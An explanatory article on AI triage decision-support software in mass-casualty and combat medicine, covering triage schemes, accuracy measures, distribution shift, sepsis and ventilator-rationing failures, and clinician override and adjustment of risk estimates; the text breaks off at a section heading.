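# AI triage decision support that clinicians can adjust or override as conditions change

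## What triage is and what triage software does

Triage is the sorting of sick or injured people by urgency, so that scarce care goes first where it will do the most good. Hospitals practise it daily, when a nurse decides who sees a doctor next. In a mass-casualty incident, casualties need more care than the people and supplies present can give. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes how the aim then shifts from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. Armies developed triage for battle casualties, and civilian ambulance services borrowed much of it.

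Triage decision-support software uses vital signs, video or written notes to estimate how badly hurt a casualty is, and many systems also propose who should receive treatment or a place on a vehicle first. A clinician accepts the proposal or changes it. Clinicians often need to change it because a triage priority depends on more than the patient's medical condition. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* (2019), a white paper from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's disaster information centre, defines triage as assigning resources based on the patient's assessment and on what is available. Carers have to weigh how long a treatment takes, how soon it must start, how much skill it needs and how many supplies it uses. In an example from Lerner and colleagues, thirty victims and four ambulances make a different problem from thirty victims and sixteen ambulances, even if the injuries are identical.

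### The four categories and how rescuers assign them

Most schemes sort living casualties into four groups. The definitions in HHS's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, come to this:

- Immediate (red tag): the casualty needs attention within minutes, an hour at most, and can benefit from it. Typically the airway, breathing or circulation is failing.
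- Delayed (yellow): the injuries are serious and may threaten life, but the casualty will probably not worsen much over several hours.
- Minimal (green, called "minor" in START): the injuries are fairly slight, and the casualty is unlikely to deteriorate over days and may be able to help with their own care.
- Expectant (black in START, grey in some other schemes): the casualty is unlikely to survive, given the injuries, the care at hand or both. Carers give pain relief and comfort, and reassess.

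A fire department and a hospital in California introduced START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021) call it the most popular disaster triage method in the world in *METASTART*. The rescuer first asks everyone who can walk to move to one place, and classes them as minimal. The rescuer then checks whether each remaining casualty is breathing, and opens the airway of anyone who is not. Those who then start to breathe are immediate, and those who do not get a black tag. A casualty is also immediate if they breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist, or cannot obey a simple command. Instead of the wrist pulse, the original version tested whether a fingertip took more than two seconds to regain its colour after a squeeze. Anyone who passes every check but cannot walk is delayed. The whole assessment takes about half a minute.

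No step in that sequence depends on the number of ambulances or surgeons. Even the black tag depends only on breathing. HHS labels that tag expectant, while Lerner and colleagues list it as deceased. The difference matters because an expectant patient is alive and may move to a higher priority when help arrives.

A US committee developed SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) after reviewing nine existing schemes and finding none validated well enough to serve as a national standard. It built the new scheme from parts of the existing ones. Rescuers ask people to walk, then to wave, and go first to those who lie still or are visibly bleeding heavily. Before assigning a category, they perform quick treatments, such as stopping major bleeding or opening an airway. They then check whether the casualty moves purposefully, has a pulse, is breathing without distress,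 and has any bleeding under control. If the casualty fails any of these checks, the flowchart in University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage* has rescuers judge whether the person is "likely to survive given current resources." They categorize the casualty as immediate if so and expectant if not. The arrival of a surgical team can therefore change a patient's category even when the patient's condition stays the same.

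Military schemes use nearly the same vocabulary. Lerner and colleagues describe one, derived from NATO triage, in which delayed casualties are those whose treatment can wait six to eight hours, and expectant casualties are those who are visibly dying or whose treatment would consume vast resources. Tag colours vary from unit to unit. Other schemes, including the Triage Sieve and the Military Sieve, use quick physiological checks much as START does. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies on trauma registers, found the Triage Sieve less accurate than both START and CareFlight, which leaves out breathing rate. It found weaker evidence that the Military Sieve outperforms all three.

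### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage ranks a casualty as less urgent than their injuries warrant, for example by putting someone who is bleeding internally in the waiting group. Over-triage ranks a casualty as more urgent than their injuries warrant. This does little harm on an ordinary day, but when carers are few, it delays treatment for people who need it sooner.

Two measures describe how well a method avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly critical casualties whom the method flags as critical, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Poor sensitivity means under-triage and poor specificity means over-triage. Lerner and colleagues report a comparison by Garner and others on the records of 1,144 trauma patients, in which START had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. Apply those figures to 100 casualties of whom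 20 are critical. START finds 17 and misses three. It also flags about 11 of the remaining 80, so the immediate group holds 28 people, 11 of whom could have waited. (Sensitivity and specificity also combine into a likelihood ratio, which tells a clinician how far a result should move a probability.)

Those 11 people are 11% of all casualties and 39% of the immediate group. Authors call both percentages the "over-triage rate", so it is easy to compare studies incorrectly.

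A method can usually gain sensitivity by giving up specificity. In *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, staff sorted written patient cards first with their usual scheme and then with a new tool. Among staff whose usual scheme was START, sensitivity rose from 91.7% to 99.2% and specificity fell from 77.2% to 65.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the hospital's spare capacity.

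START's accuracy in practice is hard to determine. Franc and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that assessors put 73% of casualties in the correct category, over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. They concluded that START is too inaccurate to be a reliable disaster tool. But most of the 32 studies in their review used simulated patients, results for correct triage ranged from 27% to 99%, and 22 studies did not state what standard defined a correct answer. There is even less evidence from real incidents. After a train crash in 2002, Kahn and others compared the tags of 132 patients with their outcomes and found that 64 tags were right, 65 were too urgent and three were not urgent enough. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* gives START's sensitivity for red casualties in that crash as 100%, with a confidence interval from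 16% to 100%. An interval that wide means that very few of the patients were truly critical, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of START's accuracy.

The delayed (yellow) group deserves the most suspicion. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* cites a study of 228 patients at a city trauma centre in which 26% of those who met the yellow criteria needed an emergency intervention within minutes of arrival. A fit young adult with a small hole in the chest may obey commands and keep a pulse until shortly before collapse, and the common triage schemes don't include a quick search for such wounds.

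Researchers disagree about how much harm over-triage does. Frykberg, reviewing past incidents, found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor patient outcomes, and many planners took this as a reason to limit over-triage. But a correlation across bombings doesn't establish cause, because a larger and more chaotic attack could worsen both the sorting and the death rate. In *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2013), Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong simulated the problem, varying triage accuracy, treatment capacity and treatment time. NewYork-Presbyterian's account of the study, *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster*, reports that over-triage alone may not be to blame, and that some of it protects critical patients whom a stricter sort would miss. The simulation is no more conclusive than the correlation, but it casts doubt on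 setting a single target for over-triage.

Repeating triage also helps. In another computer model, *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty*, a series of triage decisions at 80% accuracy let trauma teams cope with a heavy load for about as long as one perfect decision would, but the teams had less time for each urgent casualty.

### From the point of injury to surgery

Military clinicians sort casualties repeatedly because a wounded soldier passes through several teams on the way to an operating table. Comrades and the unit's medic give first aid where the soldier fell. NATO forces call the levels of treatment beyond that point "roles". A Role 1 aid station resuscitates and stabilises. Role 2 adds a small surgical team, which stops bleeding and contamination and leaves the full repair for later. Role 3 is a field hospital with specialists and wards, and Role 4 is a hospital well away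 from the fighting, usually in the soldier's own country. The same soldier can be classed as immediate for evacuation from the field and, an hour later, as delayed for the operating room, because a different group of casualties is waiting there.

Moving casualties quickly along this chain has been doctrine, known as the golden hour, since the Vietnam War. Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine*, link the US priority on fast evacuation from 2009 to a fall in military fatality rates from 13.7% to 7.6% by 2014, though other parts of trauma care also improved in those years. Such speed depends on helicopters being able to fly, and Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, point to Ukraine, where cheap air-defence weapons have made helicopter evacuation far more dangerous and medics may have to keep casualties alive much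 longer.

A medic's first steps also depend on whether anyone is shooting. Tactical Combat Casualty Care, the standard US guidance that many allies follow, separates care under fire from later care. Under fire, the medic and the casualty shoot back or take cover. Treatment is limited to little more than a tourniquet on a limb that is bleeding dangerously, and airway work waits. Behind cover, during tactical field care, the medic can check bleeding, airway, breathing and circulation in order, keep the casualty warm, treat pain and sort casualties properly. Monitoring and further treatment continue aboard the evacuation vehicle. Civilian responders to shootings take a similar approach. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* describes teams that enter areas police have cleared but not fully secured, control bleeding, move people out and leave formal sorting for later.

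### What the software puts out

"Triage software" covers products for users with different needs. A medic pinned behind a wall may want to know only whether a motionless soldier forty metres away is alive, while a surgeon at Role 2 wants to know who will die without an operation in the next hour. The products' outputs fall into a few kinds.

- A risk estimate is a probability that the casualty has some condition or will die. Rakhilin and colleagues describe military projects that aim to detect early shock, hemorrhage or air trapped in the chest, and others that forecast a patient's course up to 60 minutes ahead.
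- A category is one of the triage classes, or a rougher grade such as mild or severe.
- A ranked queue puts the casualties in order. The Sacco Triage Method, an early computer-based example, scores each patient on breathing, pulse and movement, and regroups patients as the available resources change.
- A suggested treatment names an action, for instance whether a crushed limb needs immediate amputation.

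The order in which patients are treated depends on the care available as well as their estimated risk. A casualty with a 90% chance of dying may be classed as immediate if a surgeon is free and expectant if none is coming. Someone also has to choose the level of risk at which the system raises an alarm. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and obtained an AUC of 0.874. This means that, given one patient who deteriorated or needed critical care and one who did not, the models assign the higher risk to the first patient about 87% of the time. The AUC does not measure performance at any particular alarm level. The researchers also modelled the effect of such software on 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms.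 They stress that these are scenarios, not observed results.

ATRACT, a British research system that Ahmad and colleagues built, uses body sensors and drone video to help medics judge how badly a soldier is hurt. Suppose a fragment hits a soldier in the arm, and the medic can't reach him. A chest strap measures his heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement, and radios them to a base station, while a drone films from above. Software draws a box around each person in the video and matches each box to the right strap; a mismatch would pair one soldier's pulse with another's movements. One neural network condenses the video clip into 512 numbers, and another condenses the strap's readings into 128. A final layer uses both sets to pick the most likely of six behaviours: arm injury, head injury, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling or running. The medic sees a grade of low, mild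 or severe injury, and decides whether to go forward, send someone else, shout instructions about a tourniquet or wait.

The evidence for this chain is slight so far. Healthy cadets acted out the injuries, and because their vital signs were normal, the team altered some of the readings with a model trained on intensive-care records. The best versions recognised the behaviour 85.7% of the time, or six times out of seven. Nearly every accuracy figure in the paper is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests a very small test set. The team's own video model mistook the arm injury for a collapse. In the field, such an error could send a medic across open ground for someone who could have waited. Ahmad and colleagues call the system limited for battlefield use at present.

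### Adjustment, override and delegation

Clinicians can take or give up control of such a system in different ways. One is adjustment, which means changing an input, threshold, rule or goal that can alter the outputs for many casualties. Suppose a tablet ranks fourteen casualties for evacuation on the assumption that helicopters will come within the hour. The medic then hears by radio that only trucks are coming, in four hours. She changes the expected delay, and the software recalculates the ranking, moving several casualties up or down, including some she has not yet examined.

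An override replaces one recommendation for one casualty. Suppose the software ranks a man as delayed because his pulse and breathing are steady. The medic rolls him over, finds a small wound below the edge of his body armour and marks him immediate. This doesn't change the software's rules, so it will also rank the next man with steady vital signs and a hidden wound as delayed. The override still affects other casualties, because the first man now takes a place on the truck that someone else would have had.

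Delegation means letting the system decide without a clinician approving each case. For example, a medic who has both hands in a wound while more casualties arrive might let the software send each new casualty to a treatment area.

The harm from a mistake differs in each case. A wrong delay typed into the tablet can give a dozen patients the wrong priority at once, while a wrong override mostly harms one patient and whoever that patient displaces. Under delegation, a software error may reach the patient before any clinician has seen it. The cases can also overlap. A medic who overrides ten recommendations in the same direction has probably found a setting that needs adjusting. A system that acts on its own recommendation unless somebody objects within ten seconds comes close to delegation, because a busy medic will often let the time run out.

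## Why a fixed recommendation fails when conditions change

Triage software can work as its makers intended and still give bad advice, because each recommendation depends on conditions that held when someone built or last configured the system. Five of those conditions often change in the field: the mix of injuries, the measurements available, the resources, the tactical situation and the goal of care. The software can detect some of these changes itself, but it needs a person or a data link to report the others.

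### One casualty through five changes

Suppose a soldier has a fragment wound to the belly. He is awake, with a pulse of 108 and normal blood pressure. The software puts his risk of death at 12% and classes him as delayed. Its makers built it on records of gunshot and roadside-bomb wounds, and this morning the medic configured it for helicopter evacuation within the hour.

The mix of injuries changes first, because the enemy starts dropping grenades from drones. MedGlobal's *Drones & Scalpels*, a report on medical missions to Ukraine, describes a rise in complex wounds to several parts of the body at once. In the older records, a soldier with a pulse of 108 was usually frightened or in pain. A soldier with that pulse who was hit by small fragments is more likely to be bleeding internally, so this soldier's real risk is above 12% even though his readings haven't changed. (The next section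 gives the arithmetic.) This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is now used on.

Software can detect some changes in conditions. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital model that checks whether a patient resembles those it was trained on and returns "indeterminate" if not. But that check depends on the readings looking unusual, and this soldier's readings look ordinary. When ordinary readings come to mean something new, only the patients' later outcomes reveal the change, and a front-line medic seldom learns those outcomes.

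Next the blood-pressure cuff fails. Software can easily detect the missing value, but if it fills in a typical figure, this man will look healthier than anyone knows him to be. A plausible but wrong value is harder to detect. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, cite a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on which scanner and technician produced the image. They advise hospitals to recheck a model's outputs whenever new measuring equipment arrives, and to have clinicians report such changes.

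At noon, casualties from another platoon take up the only operating table, and the surgeon will not be free for five hours. This changes the man's prospects and perhaps his place in the queue, but no sensor on his body can detect it, so a person has to enter the information or another system has to send it. *It's Not Just About the Algorithm* (Donham, 2023), an essay by a US Army officer, reports that staff still typed bed status and available blood into spreadsheets and slides by hand. Software that depends on those entries may still be using the morning's figures when it ranks casualties in the afternoon.

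Then enemy drones appear over the road. Driving the man out may now be more dangerous than keeping him where he is, and the helicopter will not come. The software could receive notice of a road closure if it is connected to the unit's command network and the enemy isn't jamming the signal. Otherwise, its recommendation will still be based on the helicopter arriving within the hour.

Finally, the commander expects an attack by evening and wants the medic to begin with soldiers who can fight again. A rifleman whose cut hand needs ten minutes' work moves ahead of the man with the belly wound. Donham expects such cases and argues that risk acceptance in combat "is not static", and that users must be able to adjust it so that commanders can conserve combat power, even at higher risk to the wounded. Whether medics should accept that goal is an ethical question for a later section. Better sensors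 would not help, because the goal is a decision that the software can only get from the people who made it.

### Risks that presuppose a hospital

The 12% itself has a hidden condition in it. A model learns from past patients, each recorded with a set of readings and a label, meaning the outcome that the model should predict. Common labels are "died" and "received a transfusion". But a patient's death depends on the wound, on the treatment and on how long the treatment took to arrive. If the time to surgery is not among the inputs, the model learns an average over the times in its records. With *x* for the readings and *t* for the time to surgery:

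risk(*x*) = Σ P(death | *x*, *t*) × P(*t* | *x*), summed over all values of *t*

The first factor describes how patients with those readings fare after a given wait. The second describes the ambulances and roads around the hospital that supplied the records.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of soldiers with this belly wound die if they reach surgery within an hour, and 60% die if they wait twelve hours. In the training records, 96 of every 100 such patients reached surgery within an hour and the other 4 waited twelve hours, so the model learns a death rate of 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 60% = 12%. At a front where 80 of every 100 wait twelve hours, the true death rate is 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 60% = 50%, but the software still shows 12%. The order of risks can change as well. A head wound that kills 30% of patients regardless of delay is deadlier than the belly wound in the training records but less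 deadly at the front, so multiplying every risk by the same factor would not correct the ranking. Adding time to surgery as an input would help if the records contain enough long waits for the model to learn from.

In real trauma records, longer delays are associated with worse outcomes. *Time-critical care gaps and systemic delays linked to higher mortality*, a study of severely injured patients in Tanzania, reports a median prehospital delay of 610 minutes for patients who died and 370 minutes for survivors. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how many deaths the delay caused. Still, it shows that there is no reason to assume a model trained on one transport system will fit another.

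Transfusion is a worse label than death in one respect, because it depends on a clinician's decision and the supply of blood as well as the patient's need. A soldier who bleeds to death where no blood is available is recorded as "not transfused". *Prehospital blood for the injured in conflict zones* reports that surgeons in Ukraine struggle to get blood to the front because they lack air support, supply is unreliable, and Russia attacks medical facilities. The same review cites US military data in which casualties who received blood before reaching hospital died at about a quarter of the rate of the others during the first 24 hours. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.08 to 0.84), and the kind of injury and early access to treatment also affected survival. Still, if blood helps even half as much, death rates from units that had it will understate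 the risk in units that don't.

Clinicians' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Its earlier predictions had probably relied on doctors' suspicions, reflected in the tests they had already ordered. A triage model that relied on the same cues would be least accurate for a lone medic, who orders no laboratory tests.

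Military projects face this problem because they borrow civilian data. TRACIR (Trauma Care In a Rucksack), a US defence project that Rakhilin and colleagues describe, trained its model on data from more than 7,000 trauma patients of a Pittsburgh medical transport service. The service had reached these patients and was taking them to a city hospital.

The war in Ukraine has departed far from such conditions. *Qualitative assessment of point of injury to Role 2+ combat casualty care* (2025) reports that danger and the tactical situation commonly limited prehospital care and forced medics to look after casualties for long periods. It also found that forward surgical posts and the aid stations below them lose effectiveness very quickly in large-scale combat. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a scoping review, also states that prolonged delays undermine the golden hour, and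 cites an estimate of 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in a little over two years.

Figures for the delay are weaker. *NATO, Wake Up* (2025), an article on the UkrMilitary website, puts evacuation times at 6 to more than 24 hours, but it was written to call for reform of medical planning, so the range is only a rough indication. One medic told the Kyiv Independent that 80% of those whom timely evacuation might have saved died at the front, and that Russian drones often find a new casualty collection point within hours. His estimate comes from his own experience and would be hard to check. The accounts agree that quick transport, which a model like TRACIR's assumes, often fails in this war. None includes a test of a triage model on Ukrainian casualties, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

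The failure of fixed recommendations matters because AI triage software is coming. In *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, expects AI support to play a major role in triage and in deciding who is evacuated first.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 caused a sudden distribution shift in hospitals. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the records company Epic Systems that alerts staff when a patient's score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

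In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used one threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
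| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The share rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell, the share would still have risen to 14%. But alerts grew by 43%, so the patients who remained or arrived were also triggering them more often.

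Finlayson and colleagues treat the episode as an extreme case of distribution shift. They argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which made the alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so they could not show that the extra alerts were false. Some may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But even a correct alert could mislead, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and responding took time that nurses could not spare.

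Nurses raised the alarm at Michigan, but software can also detect a doubling in the share of patients with alerts, without any data on outcomes. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic monitoring alongside a way for clinicians to report problems. A jump in alerts shows that something has changed, but people still have to find out whether the patients are sicker or the model is wrong.

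Sepsis models have remained in use since then, with mixed results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments with an alert system, though this is an association and the systems were of many kinds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays and found that one model caught 62% of sepsis cases and gave six false alerts for every true one.

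Models also become less accurate without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had for patients from the earlier period. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis care, still calls moving a model from one hospital to another the primary obstacle.

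### Ventilator rules built on an organ-failure score

The second failure involved a simple score and no machine learning. Early in the pandemic, US hospitals feared running out of ventilators and wrote rules for rationing them as part of their crisis standards of care. Of 26 such policies in one survey, 20 used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. Its designers meant it to describe the complications of sepsis and warned that it was not for predicting outcomes.

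Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, tested SOFA on the patients the policies covered. They studied 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia who went on ventilators in 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States between March and August 2020. Nearly 60% died or left for hospice care. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.66 for the patient's age alone.

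Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports that more than 83% of the patients scored 3 or 4 for their lungs, while large majorities scored 0 or 1 for every other organ. This may explain why the score was inadequate for triage, since a total across six organs can't separate patients well when nearly all of them have the same one failing.

Bunching of SOFA scores is a plausible explanation, but it may be incomplete. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, compared 2,648 people admitted with COVID-19 in one health system with 75,601 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. Age predicted death better than SOFA among the COVID-19 patients (0.795 against 0.679), but SOFA did better among the earlier patients (0.735 against 0.628). SOFA scores were as widely spread in the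 first group as in the second, so bunching cannot fully explain the difference. Age may matter more in COVID-19. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that the patient was unlikely to survive, yet only 33% of the COVID-19 patients above that threshold died.

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a contrary result, an AUC of 0.883 among 320 patients at a single hospital. Only 111 of them were ventilated, and distinguishing mild cases from severe ones is easier than choosing among patients who all need a ventilator. The larger studies deserve more weight for rationing. SOFA was also a worse predictor than age in a further cohort of about 15,100 ventilated patients in 86 US centres, cited in *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model*.

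Knowing that a triage scoring system is poor is not enough to tell how many deaths a rule based on it would cause. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) simulated New York State's 2015 guidelines on the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators in the Bronx. Under those guidelines, staff score a patient when the need for a ventilator arises, and again after 48 and 120 hours. They refuse or withdraw the ventilator if the score is too high or, at the later checks, if a middling score is not improving.

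The hospital had never run short of ventilators. It used 253 at the peak, and 543 of the 807 patients died. The researchers asked what would have happened with 180. Nobody in the records had gone without a ventilator, so the data contained no death rate for such patients, a clear case of the label problem. The researchers had to assume a rate, and they used 99% for the main results.

| Rule with 180 ventilators | Average deaths | Above the actual 543 |
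|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Simple rule fitted to the data | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy found, too complex to explain | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The official guidelines did barely better than taking patients in order of arrival. Of the patients they refused at the first assessment, over 40% would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so refusing people at random would have been better at that stage. The fitted rule used the same SOFA score but refused patients only at 11 or above and withdrew ventilators only at 10 or above, so it excluded fewer people. Much of the fault therefore lay in thresholds and timings that New York had chosen with hurricanes and influenza in mind. The gain of about nine lives may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers fitted and tested their rule on the same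 patients.

*Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* applied triage rules adapted from New York's to 205 ventilated patients from three New York City hospitals. The rules would have denied 117 of them a ventilator or taken them off one, and 28 of those 117 actually survived. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that no one had used official guidelines of this kind, so these losses are modelled.

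Researchers have since built scores for COVID-19, such as the one in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, but planners still often proposed SOFA for rationing when Sherak and colleagues wrote in 2024. One reason, besides habit, is that a score for a new disease must be built from records of people who have already had it, and the first hospitals to fill up have no such records.

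### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules have advantages, most obviously speed. START's check takes half a minute and has no settings for the rescuer to choose. Donham imagines a single Navy medic with 40 critically wounded Marines, and points out that people can hold only four to seven items in mind at once. A medic in that position would have to stop treating patients to revise an expected evacuation time.

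A fixed rule also gives different people the same answer. Two medics who apply START correctly to the same casualty will reach the same category, and the team at the next stop will know what the tag means. Once each unit adjusts its own thresholds, "immediate" at the collection point may no longer match "immediate" at the aid station. A fixed rule is also easier to teach, because instructors can drill one short sequence until soldiers with little medical knowledge can perform it while frightened. The sequence still works when the tablet's battery is dead.

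Fixed rules protect against favouritism because the people who write them don't yet know who will be hurt. A medic who can change a patient's priority could do so for a friend or under pressure from a commander. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that a short, readable rule lets the public argue in advance about contested questions such as whether age should count. They also found that extra information did not necessarily save more lives. Their rule based on SOFA and age led to more refusals and did worse than the one based on SOFA alone, partly because each added variable left fewer patients for estimating each risk. In their simulation, the readable rule led to about six more deaths than the complex policy, which a hospital might accept to have a rule that its staff can follow and defend.

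When a rule's assumptions fail, applying it consistently repeats the same mistake. It can also favour some people by accident. *Hospital care in times of crisis*, an article on whether German hospitals are ready for war, warns that rigid rules may in effect produce "first come, first served" and reduce the number of survivors. Treating patients in order of arrival favours those wounded closest to the hospital.

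The argument from favouritism also applies more strongly to overrides than to adjustments. An officer who changes the expected evacuation time for all casualties, without seeing their names, has much less chance to favour anyone than a medic who overrides a recommendation knowing whom it affects. Slower decisions and extra training remain drawbacks, and they are greatest for the medic nearest the fighting.

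## Estimating risk for the casualties at hand

The soldier with the belly wound had a pulse that stayed at 108 while the fighting around him changed. How much that pulse should worry a medic depends on how strongly such a reading indicates bleeding and on how many of the casualties present are bleeding. Most software combines these two factors into a single number or label. If it keeps them separate, a medic can correct the estimate of how many casualties are bleeding without anyone rebuilding the model.

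APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app from the US Army's medical research command, is a useful example because its developers published the figures needed to separate the two. HRI stands for Hemorrhage Risk Index. The app rates a casualty's risk of serious bleeding as level I (low), II (average) or III (high). It needs only heart rate and blood pressure, which it receives by Bluetooth from a monitor attached to the casualty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2024.

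### From vital signs to a risk level

Lagasse (2024), in *Vital Signs*, describes three modules. The first discards unreliable readings and checks that the rest are recent and numerous enough. It passes on the heart rate and the pulse pressure, which is the gap between the upper and lower blood-pressure figures. As a person loses blood, the heart pushes out less with each beat, so the gap tends to narrow and the heart tends to speed up. The second module uses linear regression, a weighted sum, to combine these inputs into a score from 0 to 1. The third assigns each score to one of the three levels. The app repeats the calculation every minute.

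The developers collected vital signs from 2,688 trauma patients in air ambulances in Houston and Boston and in a Boston emergency department, then excluded 1,029 of the patients for various reasons. A medic still has to triage patients whom researchers could exclude for unusable readings.

The development study, *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023), counted patients as bleeding if they had a documented bleeding injury and received at least one unit of red cells within 24 hours. The developers then validated the app on 5,895 other adult trauma patients, of whom 543 had hemorrhagic injuries. Their FDA summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, lists eight transport sites and one emergency department as the data sources. According to the research command MRDC's own account, *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025), an independent statistician analysed the data blind.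 The study ran the app on recorded vital signs, and its main analysis used the first risk level the app produced for each patient.

The main result is a likelihood ratio for each level, which is the share of bleeding patients who were at that level divided by the share of other patients who were. For level III, this is 48% (261 of 543) divided by 7% (374 of 5,352).

| Level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) |
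|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 6.88 (6.04–7.84) |

Levels I and III are informative, considering how little the app measures. But slightly more than half of the bleeding patients were not at level III, and most patients at level III were not bleeding. Two thirds of all patients were at level II, where a ratio of 0.70 hardly changes what a medic already believes.

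The study ran the app on recordings, so it can't show whether the app improves care. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *APPRAISE 2.0* lists a small pilot trial as enrolling. Clinicians treating 20 emergency patients are to see the APPRAISE trauma software's display, partly to find out whether it distracts them.

### The same level at two base rates

A likelihood ratio becomes a probability only when combined with a base rate, the share of the casualties present who have the condition. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

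odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

In the validation study, 543 patients were bleeding and 5,352 were not, a base rate of 9.2% and odds of 0.1015. For a patient at level I, the likelihood ratio of 0.18 lowers the odds to 0.1015 × 0.18 = 0.018, a probability of 1.8%. At level III, the likelihood ratio of 6.88 raises them to 0.1015 × 6.88 = 0.698, a probability of 0.698 ÷ 1.698, or 41%.

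If grenades hit a platoon in a trench and 30% of its casualties are bleeding seriously, the starting odds of serious bleeding are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429. At level I, the odds fall to 0.077, which is a probability of 7%.

| Level | Risk at a base rate of 9.2% | Risk at a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 1.8% | 7% |
| II (average) | 6.6% | 23% |
| III (high) | 41% | 75% |

A "low risk" casualty in the trench is four times as likely to be bleeding as a "low risk" patient in the study, even if their readings are identical. He is also slightly more likely to be bleeding than the study's "average" patients. Across the ratio's uncertainty interval, the risk of bleeding at level I in the trench ranges from 5% to 10%.

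The 30% is an assumption, but combat casualties do seem to bleed more often than the study's patients. *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams* (Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes 391 people whom such teams treated at Role 2 in 37 mass-casualty incidents, 19.4% of whom received blood. At that base rate, level I would mean a risk of about 4%. The 19.4% is only a rough guide to the rate at the point of injury, because some casualties die before they reach a surgical team, some of the lightly wounded never go to one, and teams sometimes run out of blood.

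### Letting the medic set the base rate

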